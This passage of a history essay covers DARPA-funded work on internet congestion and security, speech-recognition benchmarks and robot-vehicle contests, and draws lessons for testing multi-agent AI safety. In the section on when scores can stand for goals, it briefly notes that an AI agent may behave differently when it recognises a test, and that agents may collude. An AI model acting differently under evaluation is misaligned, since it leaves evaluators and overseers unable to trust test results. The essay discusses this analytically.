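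The internet was more vulnerable to congestion than the ARPANET because its gateways did less to control traffic. When a computer gets no acknowledgment for a packet, it treats the packet as lost and sends it again. On a crowded network, the packet may still be waiting in a queue. The second copy makes the queue longer, so more acknowledgments arrive late and more computers send copies, until the network is busy but delivers almost nothing new.

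John Nagle, an engineer at Ford Aerospace, described this "congestion collapse" in 1984, after working on a private company network that used the internet's protocols. He thought few others had noticed the danger because most used ARPANET equipment, which had spare capacity and could hold back a computer that sent too much. In October 1986 the internet had the first of a series of collapses. The data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and UC Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

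Van Jacobson of the laboratory and Michael Karels of the university changed the software on the sending computers. Each computer now began sending slowly. It treated a lost packet as a sign of congestion, cut its rate sharply and then raised it step by step. This worked without changing the gateways, but it relied on cooperation, since a computer that did not slow down could take more than its share of the network's capacity.

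The 1986 collapse resembled a multi-agent failure. Each computer was doing what its programmers intended, and none would have caused the harm alone. The collapse is weaker evidence about military priorities, because a civilian research network with as much spare capacity might have neglected congestion for just as long. Clark recalled in 2013 that he had not mentioned congestion in his paper, even though it was bad enough around the time he wrote it to threaten whether the internet worked at all.

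He did describe a related difficulty with performance in general. The project's specifications were to become military standards, and a government contractor cannot be expected to meet requirements that are not in the standard. The designers cared about performance but could not find a way to write it into the architecture, so they had to hope that the buyers of each network would know what to ask for.

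### Networks with other sponsors

If the military mission produced the internet's design, networks with other sponsors should look different. The comparison gives a mixed answer:

| Network or standard | Main backers | How it carried data |
|---|---|---|
| ARPANET | US defense department | in sequence, using circuits inside the network |
| Internet | US defense department | as separate datagrams |
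| CYCLADES | French public research institute | as separate datagrams |
| X.25 | telephone carriers | in sequence, as calls |
| OSI | international standards bodies | both ways |

CYCLADES does not fit a military explanation well. Louis Pouzin's group in France built the network on pure datagrams in the early 1970s, although it was not meant to survive an attack. Cerf told O'Neill that he used some of Pouzin's ideas in the first design of TCP, and that Gérard Le Lann, a member of Pouzin's group, spent a year in his laboratory. The ARPANET had military funding but delivered packets in order through circuits inside the network. The defense department's wish for survivable communications was a good reason to choose datagrams, but other people had chosen them for other reasons.

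X.25 fits the explanation better. This standard for public data networks, whose operators needed to charge for their service, kept the telephone system's idea of a call. It also guaranteed reliable delivery, and Clark complained that nobody could turn this off, even for live speech, where a late packet is worse than a missing one. Barry Wessler, one of the four people who led the work on X.25, had earlier worked at ARPA and knew the ARPANET firsthand, so ignorance of ARPA's approach doesn't explain the difference.

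OSI is a less useful comparison because the internet's designers influenced its datagram version. The military goals therefore seem to explain the weak accounting better than they explain the datagram.

### Why the internet lacked built-in security

Encryption hides the content of a message, and authentication establishes who sent it. The early internet protocols required neither. Clark's goals for a network that might have to operate in a "hostile environment" did not include security, and he discussed failures without suggesting that someone might cause them on purpose. In 2013 he found this odd and could not fully reconstruct what the designers had been thinking. He remembered that they had decided early to leave encryption to the end computers, so part of the omission was deliberate.

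The defense department was encrypting its own traffic in the same years. BBN, which had built the ARPANET's packet switches, developed the Private Line Interface, a device placed between a computer and the network. Fidler told Xconomy (*What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity*, 2019) that design work on the encryption system began in 1973 and that it was operating by 1976. Cerf recalled in a mailing-list discussion (*Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley*, 2018) that data stayed encrypted across the ARPANET between two such devices. In 1983 the military moved its computers to a separate network, so the users who most needed security were no longer on the network that civilians kept using.

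The devices depended on a central authority to hand out keys. This suits an armed force, where every computer ultimately serves the same principal, but it does not work for strangers with no common superior. Public-key cryptography made it possible to avoid this problem by letting people publish one key and keep a matching one secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and a practical method, RSA, followed in 1977.

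Cerf has given several reasons for leaving encryption out of the original internet protocols. *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start* (Leyden, 2014) reported that engineers had wanted an encryption layer in the original TCP/IP specifications. Cerf had access to advanced cryptographic tools through a classified project at Stanford for the National Security Agency, but Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start* quotes him as saying, "I couldn't share that with my friends." In Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, he blamed timing, since he and his colleagues standardized the protocols in 1978, before anyone had a practical, unclassified implementation. In an interview relayed by KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, he said he had been working on the internet for five years, wanted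 to see whether it worked, and did not want to stop to add cryptography.

Secrecy and timing can explain the first version of the protocols, but they explain less about the following decade. Network security was not entirely secret, since the civilian National Bureau of Standards published the 173-page *Design alternatives for computer network security* (Cole, 1978). The ARPANET did not switch to TCP/IP until January 1983, more than five years after RSA appeared, and security was still not among Clark's goals in 1988.

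The usual explanation is that the users trusted one another. Alex McKenzie, who worked on the ARPANET at BBN, told Xconomy that its builders were mostly dealing with friendly people who were not trying to break anything. They also thought they were building a prototype and expected someone else to learn from their mistakes. Fidler calls this account "not wrong, but incomplete" because it leaves out the encrypted military work.

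That work also counts against blaming a military mission in itself. Baran had a military mission and proposed encrypting everything. The rivals with civilian backers offer no clear contrast either. X.25 had no encryption, and OSI acquired some of its security specifications from a National Security Agency program in the late 1980s, according to CircleID (2019). The defense mission does seem to explain where security was developed. The department protected the traffic it cared about with separate devices, so it had little need to change the shared protocols. Civilians on the open network had little reason to ask for more security, and could not easily have adopted a system that relied on a central authority for keys.

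Cerf has said that security can be added to the internet later, and he was largely right about encryption, because two computers can start encrypting their messages without anyone else's agreement. Authenticating packets inside the network is harder, because many independent operators would have to change their equipment together. Clark noted in 2013 that engineers had proposed signed source addresses and several similar additions, and that none seemed to have caught on.

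## Numerical targets and shared tests: speech recognition

DARPA's speech researchers had a numerical target from the start, unlike the internet's designers, who worked for the same agency in the same years but never found a way to write performance into their specifications. DARPA funded research on speech recognition, which turns spoken words into text or commands, in two separate periods and tested it differently in each. From 1971 to 1976, each team built a system for its own task and tried to reach a fixed standard by the end of the program. From the mid-1980s, the teams worked on the same recordings and competed for the lowest error rate.

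### Pierce's letter

John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that invented the transistor, published a two-page letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in 1969. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". His more serious complaint was that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, so their work was "an experience, not an experiment". He also doubted that a machine could type whatever people said unless it knew the language about as well as a native speaker.

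After the letter, anyone who wanted to fund speech recognition had to answer the charge that they were paying for glamour. That may be why DARPA set such detailed targets in 1971, though this is an inference. The letter's link to the tests of the 1980s is better supported. Mark Liberman, a linguist who once worked at Bell Labs, says that by then no program without objective evaluation could have won funding in the United States.

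Pierce might not have liked DARPA's later tests. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) points out that his letter also attacked evaluation by numbers. A recognizer that got 95% of words right under one set of conditions could do far worse under another, so the figure was hard to interpret. Pierce also thought that matching patterns in data was a kind of "artful deception" that would succeed faster than science and teach less. An earlier committee he chaired, on machine translation, had recommended peer review for basic research and measures of speed, cost and quality for practical work. DARPA's tests applied numerical scores to both kinds of work.

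### The target of 1971

A study group led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the specification for what became the Speech Understanding Research program. At the time, programs by Raj Reddy could recognize about 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy. Newell's group asked for ten times the vocabulary, in connected speech, within five years. Dennis Klatt of MIT reviewed the outcome in 1977 and set the specification beside the results of Harpy, the most successful system:

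| Item | Target | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | connected | connected |
| Speakers | many, cooperative | five |
| Setting | quiet room, good microphone | computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Adjustment to each speaker | slight | 20 to 30 training sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Language | artificial grammar, constrained task | artificial grammar, document retrieval |
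| Semantic error | under 10% | 5% |
| Speed | a few times real time on a machine running 100 million instructions a second | about 28 million instructions per second of speech |

Semantic error is the share of sentences that the system misunderstands. A system could mishear a word and still pass if it carried out the right request. Harpy took about 80 seconds to process each second of speech on the computer it used, but it would have taken less than a third of a second on the much faster machine that the specification assumed.

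Carnegie Mellon also built Hearsay-II, which worked differently. Separate programs, called knowledge sources, specialized in elements of speech such as syllables, words and phrases. Each posted its guesses in a shared database, the "blackboard", where the others could extend them or add competing ones. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe a listener who is unsure whether a speaker said "till" or "tell", and later "rings" or "brings". Knowledge of grammar and of the situation helps the listener choose among the four possible phrases.

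Harpy instead combined the grammar, vocabulary and pronunciations into one large network before processing any speech. Each path through the network was a permitted sentence. Harpy then compared the incoming sound with many paths at once and dropped those that scored too far below the best match.

The company BBN built HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", to answer questions about a travel budget, such as "How much is left in the speech understanding budget?" The System Development Corporation (SDC) built a fourth system, for questions about ships. Klatt's review gave these results:

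| System | Sentences understood | Average number of possible next words |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 95% | 33 |
| Hearsay-II, narrower grammar | about 90% | 33 |
| Hearsay-II, wider grammar | 74% | 46 |
| HWIM | 44% | 195 |
| SDC's system | 24% | 105 |

The branching factor in the right-hand column, which is the average number of words a system's grammar allowed after any given word, matters as much as the score. It was about 33 for Harpy, which had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, and about 195 for HWIM. HWIM's grammar therefore allowed roughly 7,000 times as many five-word sentences (195⁵ divided by 33⁵). The specification set the vocabulary size but not the branching factor, so a team could make the test much easier by restricting the grammar. Because the teams also had different tasks, nobody could tell how much of HWIM's low score came from a worse recognizer and how much from a harder problem.

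### Passing the test and losing the money

By the letter of the specification, Harpy had met the target. The program still ended in 1976 without a successor.

In his 1975 message to AI researchers, Licklider wrote that Heilmeier had criticized the speech program because it wasn't tied to an application the armed services would take over. Heilmeier wanted computers to pick out key words in a stream of speech and read Morse code through noise, but he would accept speech understanding only if it had a clear military use. The 1971 specification described a scientific advance and named no user, so meeting all of its targets would not have satisfied him.

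BBN's researchers wrote that none of the program's systems was ready for immediate application. William Meisel, an industry analyst, later observed that the most successful one had virtually no linguistic abilities, even though the program had set out to use linguistic knowledge. *A Framework For Speech Understanding* (Paxton, 1977) described the aim as recognizing speech with "extensive use of grammatical, semantic, and contextual constraints". Harpy met the numerical targets by using a modest amount of such knowledge very efficiently, and under the specification, nothing beyond meeting the targets earned extra credit.

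Hearsay-II is the clearest example of valuable work that the target did not measure. It was two to twenty times slower than Harpy and a little less accurate. But Erman and colleagues described it as a general way to coordinate independent processes that solve a problem together, and researchers soon adapted it to interpret sensor data, images and the structure of proteins. Victor Lesser, one of its designers, later helped found the study of cooperating AI agents. Hearsay-II was probably more important than Harpy for anyone interested in groups of agents.

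### The same recordings for everyone

DARPA largely stayed out of speech recognition for most of the next decade. It returned in the 1980s with Strategic Computing, a large program that set its goals with military applications in mind. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the speech targets included recognizing 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy environment. These targets were numerical, like those of 1971, but they now had intended users.

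The new method of testing came from program managers. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson 2024), a history based on 45 interviews and a large collection of papers, credits the idea to Allen Sears, who had only a small budget for speech in 1985. Charles Wayne, who had just come from the National Security Agency, organized the first competition in 1987. Liberman gives Wayne most of the credit.

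In a shared test, DARPA chose a task and paid for speech recordings for it. Teams used some of the recordings, with correct transcripts, to develop their systems. The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, held back the rest until the day of the test. Every team then ran its system on the held-back recordings, the bureau scored all the output in the same way, and the teams explained their methods to one another.

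This removed the confusion over HWIM, since every team was now tested on the same sentences. It also ranked teams by error rate instead of setting a threshold like the 1971 target, so teams had a reason to keep improving after reaching any given level. Each year, managers could show their superiors the curve of error rates as evidence of progress.

Some researchers hated the regular testing. Liberman told Koch and Peterson that one colleague compared it to "being in first grade again". But people who had objected to two tests a year were soon scoring their own systems every hour, because they had the data and the scoring formula on their own computers. Other groups took part without DARPA money. The Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992 because researchers had too little data they could share (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development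 and Sharing*).

### Word error rate

The usual score for a speech recognizer is its word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's output with a correct transcript so that they differ as little as possible, then counts three kinds of mistake:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose a speaker says the seven words "do not enter the building before noon". One system outputs "do not enter a building before noon", with one substitution. Another outputs "do enter the building before noon", with one deletion. Both have an error rate of 1/7, or about 14%, although only the second turns a prohibition into an order.

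The semantic error measure used in the 1970s would have distinguished the two systems, because the first interpreted the request correctly and the second did not. But that measure requires a task with a clear test of understanding, such as finding the right document. Counting word errors works for any recording that people can transcribe, so it was easy to apply to one kind of speech after another.

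DARPA kept changing the kind of speech used in its tests. In one early shared task, Resource Management, speakers read aloud questions about naval ships, drawn from a vocabulary of 997 words. In the late 1980s Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx system at Carnegie Mellon got 96% of the words right when the grammar left about 20 likely choices for each word, 94% with about 60 choices, and 71% when any word could follow any other. Later tests used newspaper articles read aloud, broadcast news and ordinary telephone conversations.

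Error rates rose each time the field moved to harder speech, then fell again. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, an IBM system considered good in 1995 had an error rate of 43%. IBM's 2004 system had a rate of 15.2%, and in 2017 Microsoft reported 5.1%, about the same as the rate for professional transcribers. No single test could have guided the field for thirty years, so the field depended heavily on managers who replaced a task once it became too easy.

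### How the statistical methods won

The 1987 competition had two entrants. Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon used hand-written rules, and BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as a series of hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing particular sounds. Software estimates those probabilities from recordings, so a linguist doesn't have to supply them.

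A recognizer of this kind looks for the words with the highest value of

probability of the words × probability of the sound, given the words

In the earlier example of "till Bob" and "tell Bob", suppose the sound fits "till" slightly better, with a probability of 0.3 against 0.2, but people say "tell Bob" with a probability of 0.01 and "till Bob" with a probability of only 0.001. The system multiplies the two probabilities for each phrase, gets 0.002 for "tell Bob" and 0.0003 for "till Bob", and chooses "tell Bob". Hearsay-II might have reached the same answer through rules of grammar, but the statistical system needs only a large collection of text in which "tell Bob" is more common.

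Koch and Peterson report that BBN won narrowly in 1987. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively. Carnegie Mellon soon switched to the statistical approach with Sphinx, which came out of Reddy's own group and also used hidden Markov models.

The statistical approach originated outside DARPA's tests. Xiaochang Li's history *There's No Data Like More Data* (2023) traces it to Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which in the 1970s began treating speech recognition as a data-processing problem rather than an attempt to imitate human listeners. Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* credits him with persuading researchers to adopt these methods and with promoting competitive evaluation. Church cites an analysis of about 16,500 computational linguistics papers that dates that field's turn to statistical methods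 to two 1988 papers, one from IBM and one he wrote at Bell Labs. He also mentions cheaper data and the funding drought, which had left researchers willing to try something modest that worked.

The shared tests probably determined how fast the statistical methods spread and how completely they replaced competing methods. DARPA was in a strong position to spread the statistical methods. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) concludes that the agency provided most US support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s.

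The victory went further than its leaders had wanted. Church and his colleagues had asked for "a seat at the table" in the early 1990s and found twenty years later that there was "no longer much room for anything else". Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that few papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but that omitting one was unusual a decade later.

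An average score also affects which improvements seem worth making. Linguists cared about links between distant words, as in "the man who said that the ships had left is arriving", where "is" has to agree with "man" rather than the nearer "ships". Church writes that attempts to handle unusual cases like this tended to break more sentences than they fixed. A team that wanted a better score was right to ignore such cases, however interesting they were scientifically.

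The sponsor's interests also influenced the choice of task. Much of the research on machine translation in those years dealt with translation into English, which suited a government that wanted to know what the rest of the world was saying. Microsoft, which wanted to sell products abroad, worked on translation out of English, although the error formula was the same in both directions.

### Do shared tests narrow a field?

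Koch and Peterson make the broadest case against shared tests, which computer scientists now usually call benchmarks. They argue that benchmarks turned AI from a field with many ideas about what counted as a good theory into one that valued predictive accuracy above everything else. DARPA chose the problems, divided them into measurable tasks and rewarded the winners with money. Conferences eventually expected a record score, and the safest way to get one was to make a small change to the current best system. They call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a field that concentrates on a single approach, in this case ever-larger deep learning models.

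They support this with data on about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues. From 2013 the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply, while the number on rival methods such as support vector machines and Bayesian models stayed flat. As in the dispute over Cold War physics, the rival methods' shrinking share of papers does not show whether they lost researchers or just failed to attract new ones.

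The timing complicates any simple version of the argument, because benchmarks had already dominated speech recognition for twenty years before 2013, and machine learning research was diverse in those years. Decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models each had a period of popularity. Koch and Peterson attribute this diversity to other standards that still counted. Early machine learning papers, for instance, often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave credit to methods that learned from little data. The field narrowed when graphics processors and huge datasets let one family of methods improve steadily with size, and when a few large companies could pay for it. A benchmark on its own seems compatible with many approaches as long as they score about equally well.

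The best argument for shared tests is that they can overturn the opinion of the field's leading figures, as they did in 1987 and again in 2012. Neural networks were out of fashion when one of them, AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet competition in image recognition by more than ten percentage points. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and that only a striking result on a familiar benchmark began to change minds. Before shared tests, an outsider with a better method had little chance. According to Koch and Peterson, program managers judged AI projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked, and the grantees kept a "code of silence" about each other's failures.

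Both sides can be right, because they are describing different kinds of openness. A shared test lets anyone propose a new way to reduce the error, but it gives them no reason to ask whether that error is the right thing to reduce. A researcher in 1990 who wanted to know how a recognizer could signal that it had misheard an important word would have had nothing to submit to the test.

Two recent papers add evidence but do not settle the matter. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging machine learning research by its ideas, collects results showing that the choice of test set often decides which model comes out ahead, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gain. Pierce made much the same complaint about the 95% figures of the 1960s. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015, the number of papers using deep learning has grown faster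 than total output in all four broad domains of science, while the use of linear and logistic regression, which researchers often choose to explain a result, has stagnated or fallen behind. That fits Koch and Peterson's prediction that the monoculture would spread, but better software and more data could have produced the same trend without any influence from benchmarks.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* takes a more favorable view. Machine learning researchers put test data on the internet and competed over it for years, whereas statisticians would have locked it away. By the usual rules, this should have made the scores meaningless, but benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." The record supports this for comparing methods on a fixed task. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines a different use, in which scientists treat a benchmark score as proof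 of something broader than the test was built to show.

### When a score can stand for a goal

Word error rate worked well because transcription has several convenient properties that safety often lacks, especially when safety depends on how agents interact.

- People can agree on the right answer. Two listeners will produce nearly the same transcript of a clear recording. A test for collusion would need a label that nobody could supply with certainty, as the indirect evidence from the German petrol stations shows.
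- Mistakes that count the same do similar harm. This was already doubtful for speech, as the missing "not" shows. It is much less true for a group of agents that wastes a little time in 99 runs and destroys a shared resource in the hundredth.
- The test resembles the intended use. Church and Hestness describe "Godfrey's Gap", named after the speech researcher Jack Godfrey, who saw that systems did much better on academic tests than on the tasks sponsors cared about. Agents released today will meet agents that other companies have yet to build, so no test set can include them.
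- The material does not react. A recording stays the same however good the recognizer becomes. An AI agent may behave differently if it recognizes a test, and other agents will adapt to whatever it does.
- The unit under test is the unit that can fail. A recognizer makes its errors alone. The two driving models with different national conventions could each have passed a test alone.

Rare failures are also expensive to test for. A recognizer with a 5% error rate makes about 250 mistakes in 5,000 words, which is plenty to study and compare. If a system has a serious accident once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will most likely show none. As a rule of thumb, *n* runs without a failure let you say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Each run of a multi-agent system involves the whole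 group. A program manager with three years and a fixed budget will find it far easier to score the agents' average performance.

Some multi-agent problems would still make good shared tests. Dividing nine agents between two services has a known best result, so anyone can measure how far a group falls short of it, and hundreds of runs cost little. But this task measures miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues expect to ease anyway, and collusion is much harder to score.

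## Demonstrations and contests: robotics

Strategic Computing, the program that brought DARPA back to speech recognition in the 1980s, also paid for a robot vehicle. The vehicle project had to show the robot driving along a road on an announced date, in front of officials and sometimes reporters, rather than lower an error rate.

A speech team could learn something from entering a recognizer that got only 70% of the words right, but a vehicle that handles only 70% of the bends will leave the road. All its parts have to work together on the day, usually on a course that its builders have seen or can guess at. Demonstrations therefore push teams to work on integration, which a shared test of one component doesn't measure. They also favor methods that already work over ones that might be better in five years.

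### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to persuade Congress to support Strategic Computing, and he built his case around three military machines. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, thought it pointless to promise particular machines when nobody could predict the results of the research, but Cooper got his way. One of the machines was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which would scout a battlefield without a crew. According to the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, the plan was for it to drive on roads at 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990.

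Clinton Kelly, who helped run the project, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, and thought their answers were far too cautious. He told Roland and Shiman, whose *Strategic Computing* (2002) is a history of the program, that he took the researchers' numbers and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. The Army, the intended user, saw no pressing need for a robot vehicle and would not fund its early development.

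Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract, and the University of Maryland supplied vision software. Late in 1984 DARPA moved the first demonstration up six months, to May 1985. According to the Good Science Project, which draws on Roland and Shiman, the company met the new date by buying standard parts, and may have picked its image processor because a Maryland researcher already knew the machine. The software found the edges of the road in each camera image and calculated a center line. When an image looked unreliable, as happened for about 15% of the way, the vehicle followed a path calculated from earlier images. The vehicle covered roughly 1,000 meters in 1,000 seconds, about a thousand times faster than earlier outdoor robots.

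In November 1985 it passed a harder test without relying on old images, using a laser scanner and a digital map of the track. By 1987 it had reached 20 km/h and could avoid obstacles on the road.

These were real advances, but they made the vehicle look more capable than it was. A change in the light could make it behave differently from one day to the next, and engineers had to retune the first road-following method by hand for each road. A more general method would have been better, but the next demonstration was always only a few months away. For one demonstration, a subcontractor wrote an obstacle-avoidance program that worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. When the vehicle later drove across open country, the organizers chose routes with no obstacles too small for it to detect, so its published speeds are a poor guide to how it would have done on unfamiliar ground.

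The schedule also strained relations with the universities. DARPA had meant the vehicle to be a test bed for its vision researchers, but Martin Marietta needed it for rehearsals and ran 400 tests in one two-month period. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, thought deadlines might discourage the company from trying untested methods. He arranged for Carnegie Mellon University to build a second vehicle, NavLab, funded from early 1986. NavLab had no yearly speed target, so its researchers could try accurate but very slow methods and wait for faster computers. They also helped Martin Marietta install better software. Relations between the company and the university were cool at first but improved enough that Martin Marietta enrolled an employee as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon to act as a go-between.

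After the November 1987 demonstration, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that the program was "too much demo-driven". He said the contractor spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. Kanade was not a neutral judge, since his university ran the other vehicle, but the review panel's recommendations led DARPA to drop the milestones. DARPA then offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, but few wanted it. They were more interested in collecting images from its sensors to take back to their laboratories. DARPA canceled the program in April 1988.

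Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student in the NavLab group, developed the most important new driving method of those years. He trained a neural network called ALVINN to steer by letting it observe a person driving, and by 1991 it could drive on roads at over 80 km/h. ALVINN gives Kanade's complaint only limited support. Pomerleau published his first paper on it in 1988, when the Autonomous Land Vehicle was already finished, so Martin Marietta could hardly have used it. Strategic Computing had also raised DARPA's annual spending on image understanding from $2–3 million to $8–9 million, and the promise of machines like the vehicle had helped persuade Congress to provide that money.

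### Two races across the desert

In 2003 DARPA decided to offer a prize for a driverless vehicle instead of hiring a contractor to build one. Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA (2006), the agency's report to Congress, sets out the rules of the second race, held in 2005. Each vehicle had to drive itself the whole way with nobody on board and finish within ten hours. Team leaders had to be US citizens, and teams could not charge their costs to a government contract. DARPA closed the race area to teams more than two months before the start and revealed the exact route two hours before it.

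| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Mojave Desert | desert near Primm, Nevada | streets of a closed air base |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Length | 142 miles | 132 miles | about 60 miles |
| Finishers | none | five, four of them within ten hours | six |
| Best result | about 7 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes | just over 4 hours |
| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million |

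In 2004 Carnegie Mellon's entry went farthest, about seven miles, before it took a hairpin turn too fast. Another vehicle hit a fence, and some never left the start. Nineteen months later, all but one of the 23 finalists beat that distance. Stanford University's Stanley won at an average of 19.1 miles per hour, about 11 minutes ahead of the next finisher. The fifth finisher, a large truck called TerraMax, spent the night in the desert with its engine running and completed the route the next day.

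DARPA thought every vehicle in the 2005 final was mechanically able to finish and that the race was mostly a contest of software. Stanley, Stanford's entry, was an ordinary Volkswagen Touareg with lasers, a camera and radar on its roof. Its computers combined the sensor readings into a map of drivable ground and used the map to set direction and speed. Martin Marietta's engineers had tuned their software by hand, but the Stanford team relied partly on machine learning, so its software learned from repeated exposure what passable ground looked like to its sensors. The team also had a complete prototype driving in December 2004, ten months before the race, and a separate group to test it.

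The desert was hard on steering and sensors but had almost no traffic. DARPA started the vehicles five minutes apart, set a speed limit for each stretch, and had a crew follow each vehicle with a remote stop switch. The agency told Congress that the race had shown that vehicles could cross rough country at useful speeds, but that future missions would also need vehicles that could work near people on foot in towns.

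### City traffic without pedestrians

The Urban Challenge of November 2007 addressed half of that problem. On a former air base in California, robot cars had to merge, pass, park and take their turn at four-way stops in traffic with one another and 30 Ford Tauruses driven by professionals. DARPA gave the teams a map two days before the race and the list of checkpoints five minutes before each car set off. About 150 officials judged the driving by the California Driver Handbook, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, ahead of Stanford's Junior and Virginia Tech's Odin. According to DARPA's 2007 page, Junior crossed the line a minute before Boss, but DARPA's current page puts Boss 19 minutes ahead. The judges also counted traffic offenses, so the first car to finish did not necessarily win.

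The contest left out much of what makes city driving difficult:

- No pedestrians or cyclists used the course.
- There were no traffic lights, and the map marked the places where cars had to stop, so a car did not need to read signs.
- The human drivers were professionals who knew they were sharing the road with robots.
- The race took place in daylight, in dry weather.

All of these, especially pedestrians, became important once companies took driverless cars onto public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. DARPA can't fairly be blamed for leaving pedestrians out of its 2007 contest, because it would have been irresponsible to put people in front of those cars. One of them, TerraMax,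 nearly drove into a building. Any contest about safety will face the same difficulty, because the situations that matter most are often too dangerous to stage.

The race produced one of the first collisions between full-sized robot cars when MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet tried to use the same lane and bumped sides at low speed. Engineers from MIT and Cornell, led by Luke Fletcher of MIT, later compared the two cars' logs and found several causes, including a failure to anticipate what the other vehicle would do. Other cars also drove oddly. MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007) contrasts the hesitation of Talos and the University of Pennsylvania's car with the confident driving of Junior and Boss.

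Unusually for a military program, eleven teams ran their cars on the same streets, with each car acting for its own team and only traffic laws coordinating them. But DARPA scored each car separately, so teams had little to gain from studying how different designs behaved together until two of the cars collided.

### The Robotics Challenge

DARPA's next large robotics contest grew out of the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Robohub's *DARPA's Robotics Challenge* explains that robots sent into the plant had struggled most with communication, because heavy shielding weakened their signals and the power was out. In the finals of June 2015, each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Each task was worth one point, and the faster robot won a tie.

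DARPA deliberately degraded the communications link between the robots and their operators. At its worst, the link was about as fast as a 1990s dial-up modem, according to Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*, and DARPA planned interruptions of up to a minute. An operator who steered every movement remotely would therefore lose control of the robot partway through a step. Slower links at the 2013 trials had already led some teams to change how they controlled their robots. At those trials, MIT's operators had to give their robot separate commands to find a drill, walk to the table and pick it up. Afterwards the team combined these into one command, its leader Seth Teller told Communications of the ACM. By degrading the link, DARPA made autonomy, a neglected ability, worth points without telling teams how to achieve it.

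The rule produced less autonomy than some spectators had hoped for. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects explanations from many of the teams. No robot was fully autonomous or fully remote-controlled. Robots generally kept their own balance and planned their own steps, while people pointed out the door handle or the valve. Teams relied heavily on a 9,600-baud link that stayed open throughout and could carry about a thousand characters a second. Most robots had only one plan for each task.

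Teams had also prepared for the communication interruptions described in the rules, but not for others. The WPI-CMU team, which included most of the paper's contributors, lost its connection for at least six minutes in an area where DARPA had promised a good one. The team could easily have programmed its robot to continue alone, but had not thought to. CHIMP, another Carnegie Mellon robot, crashed its car after an unscheduled loss of contact, when it could have stopped.

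Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report, and the public mostly remembers the falls. Most of the humanoid robots fell, and none of the two-legged ones that fell got up again. Atkeson and colleagues had suspected that robots fell because they moved too fast, but found no evidence of it. Haste seems to have affected the operators instead. All of the top six teams made at least one serious operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. CHIMP's operators were trying for a fast time, while WPI-CMU's tried only for points and used almost the whole hour. WPI-CMU's robot did not fall on either day. It also had software that froze it when it started to push itself over, giving the operator time to step in.

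### Swarms and packs

Since then, DARPA has also demonstrated robots in groups. OFFSET, short for OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics, ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to give small infantry units up to 250 flying and driving robots for missions in cities. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a swarm system, and smaller teams worked in short projects called sprints to add tactics, sensors and better ways to control a swarm. The program held six field experiments of increasing difficulty. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020) describes the third, a simulated urban raid.

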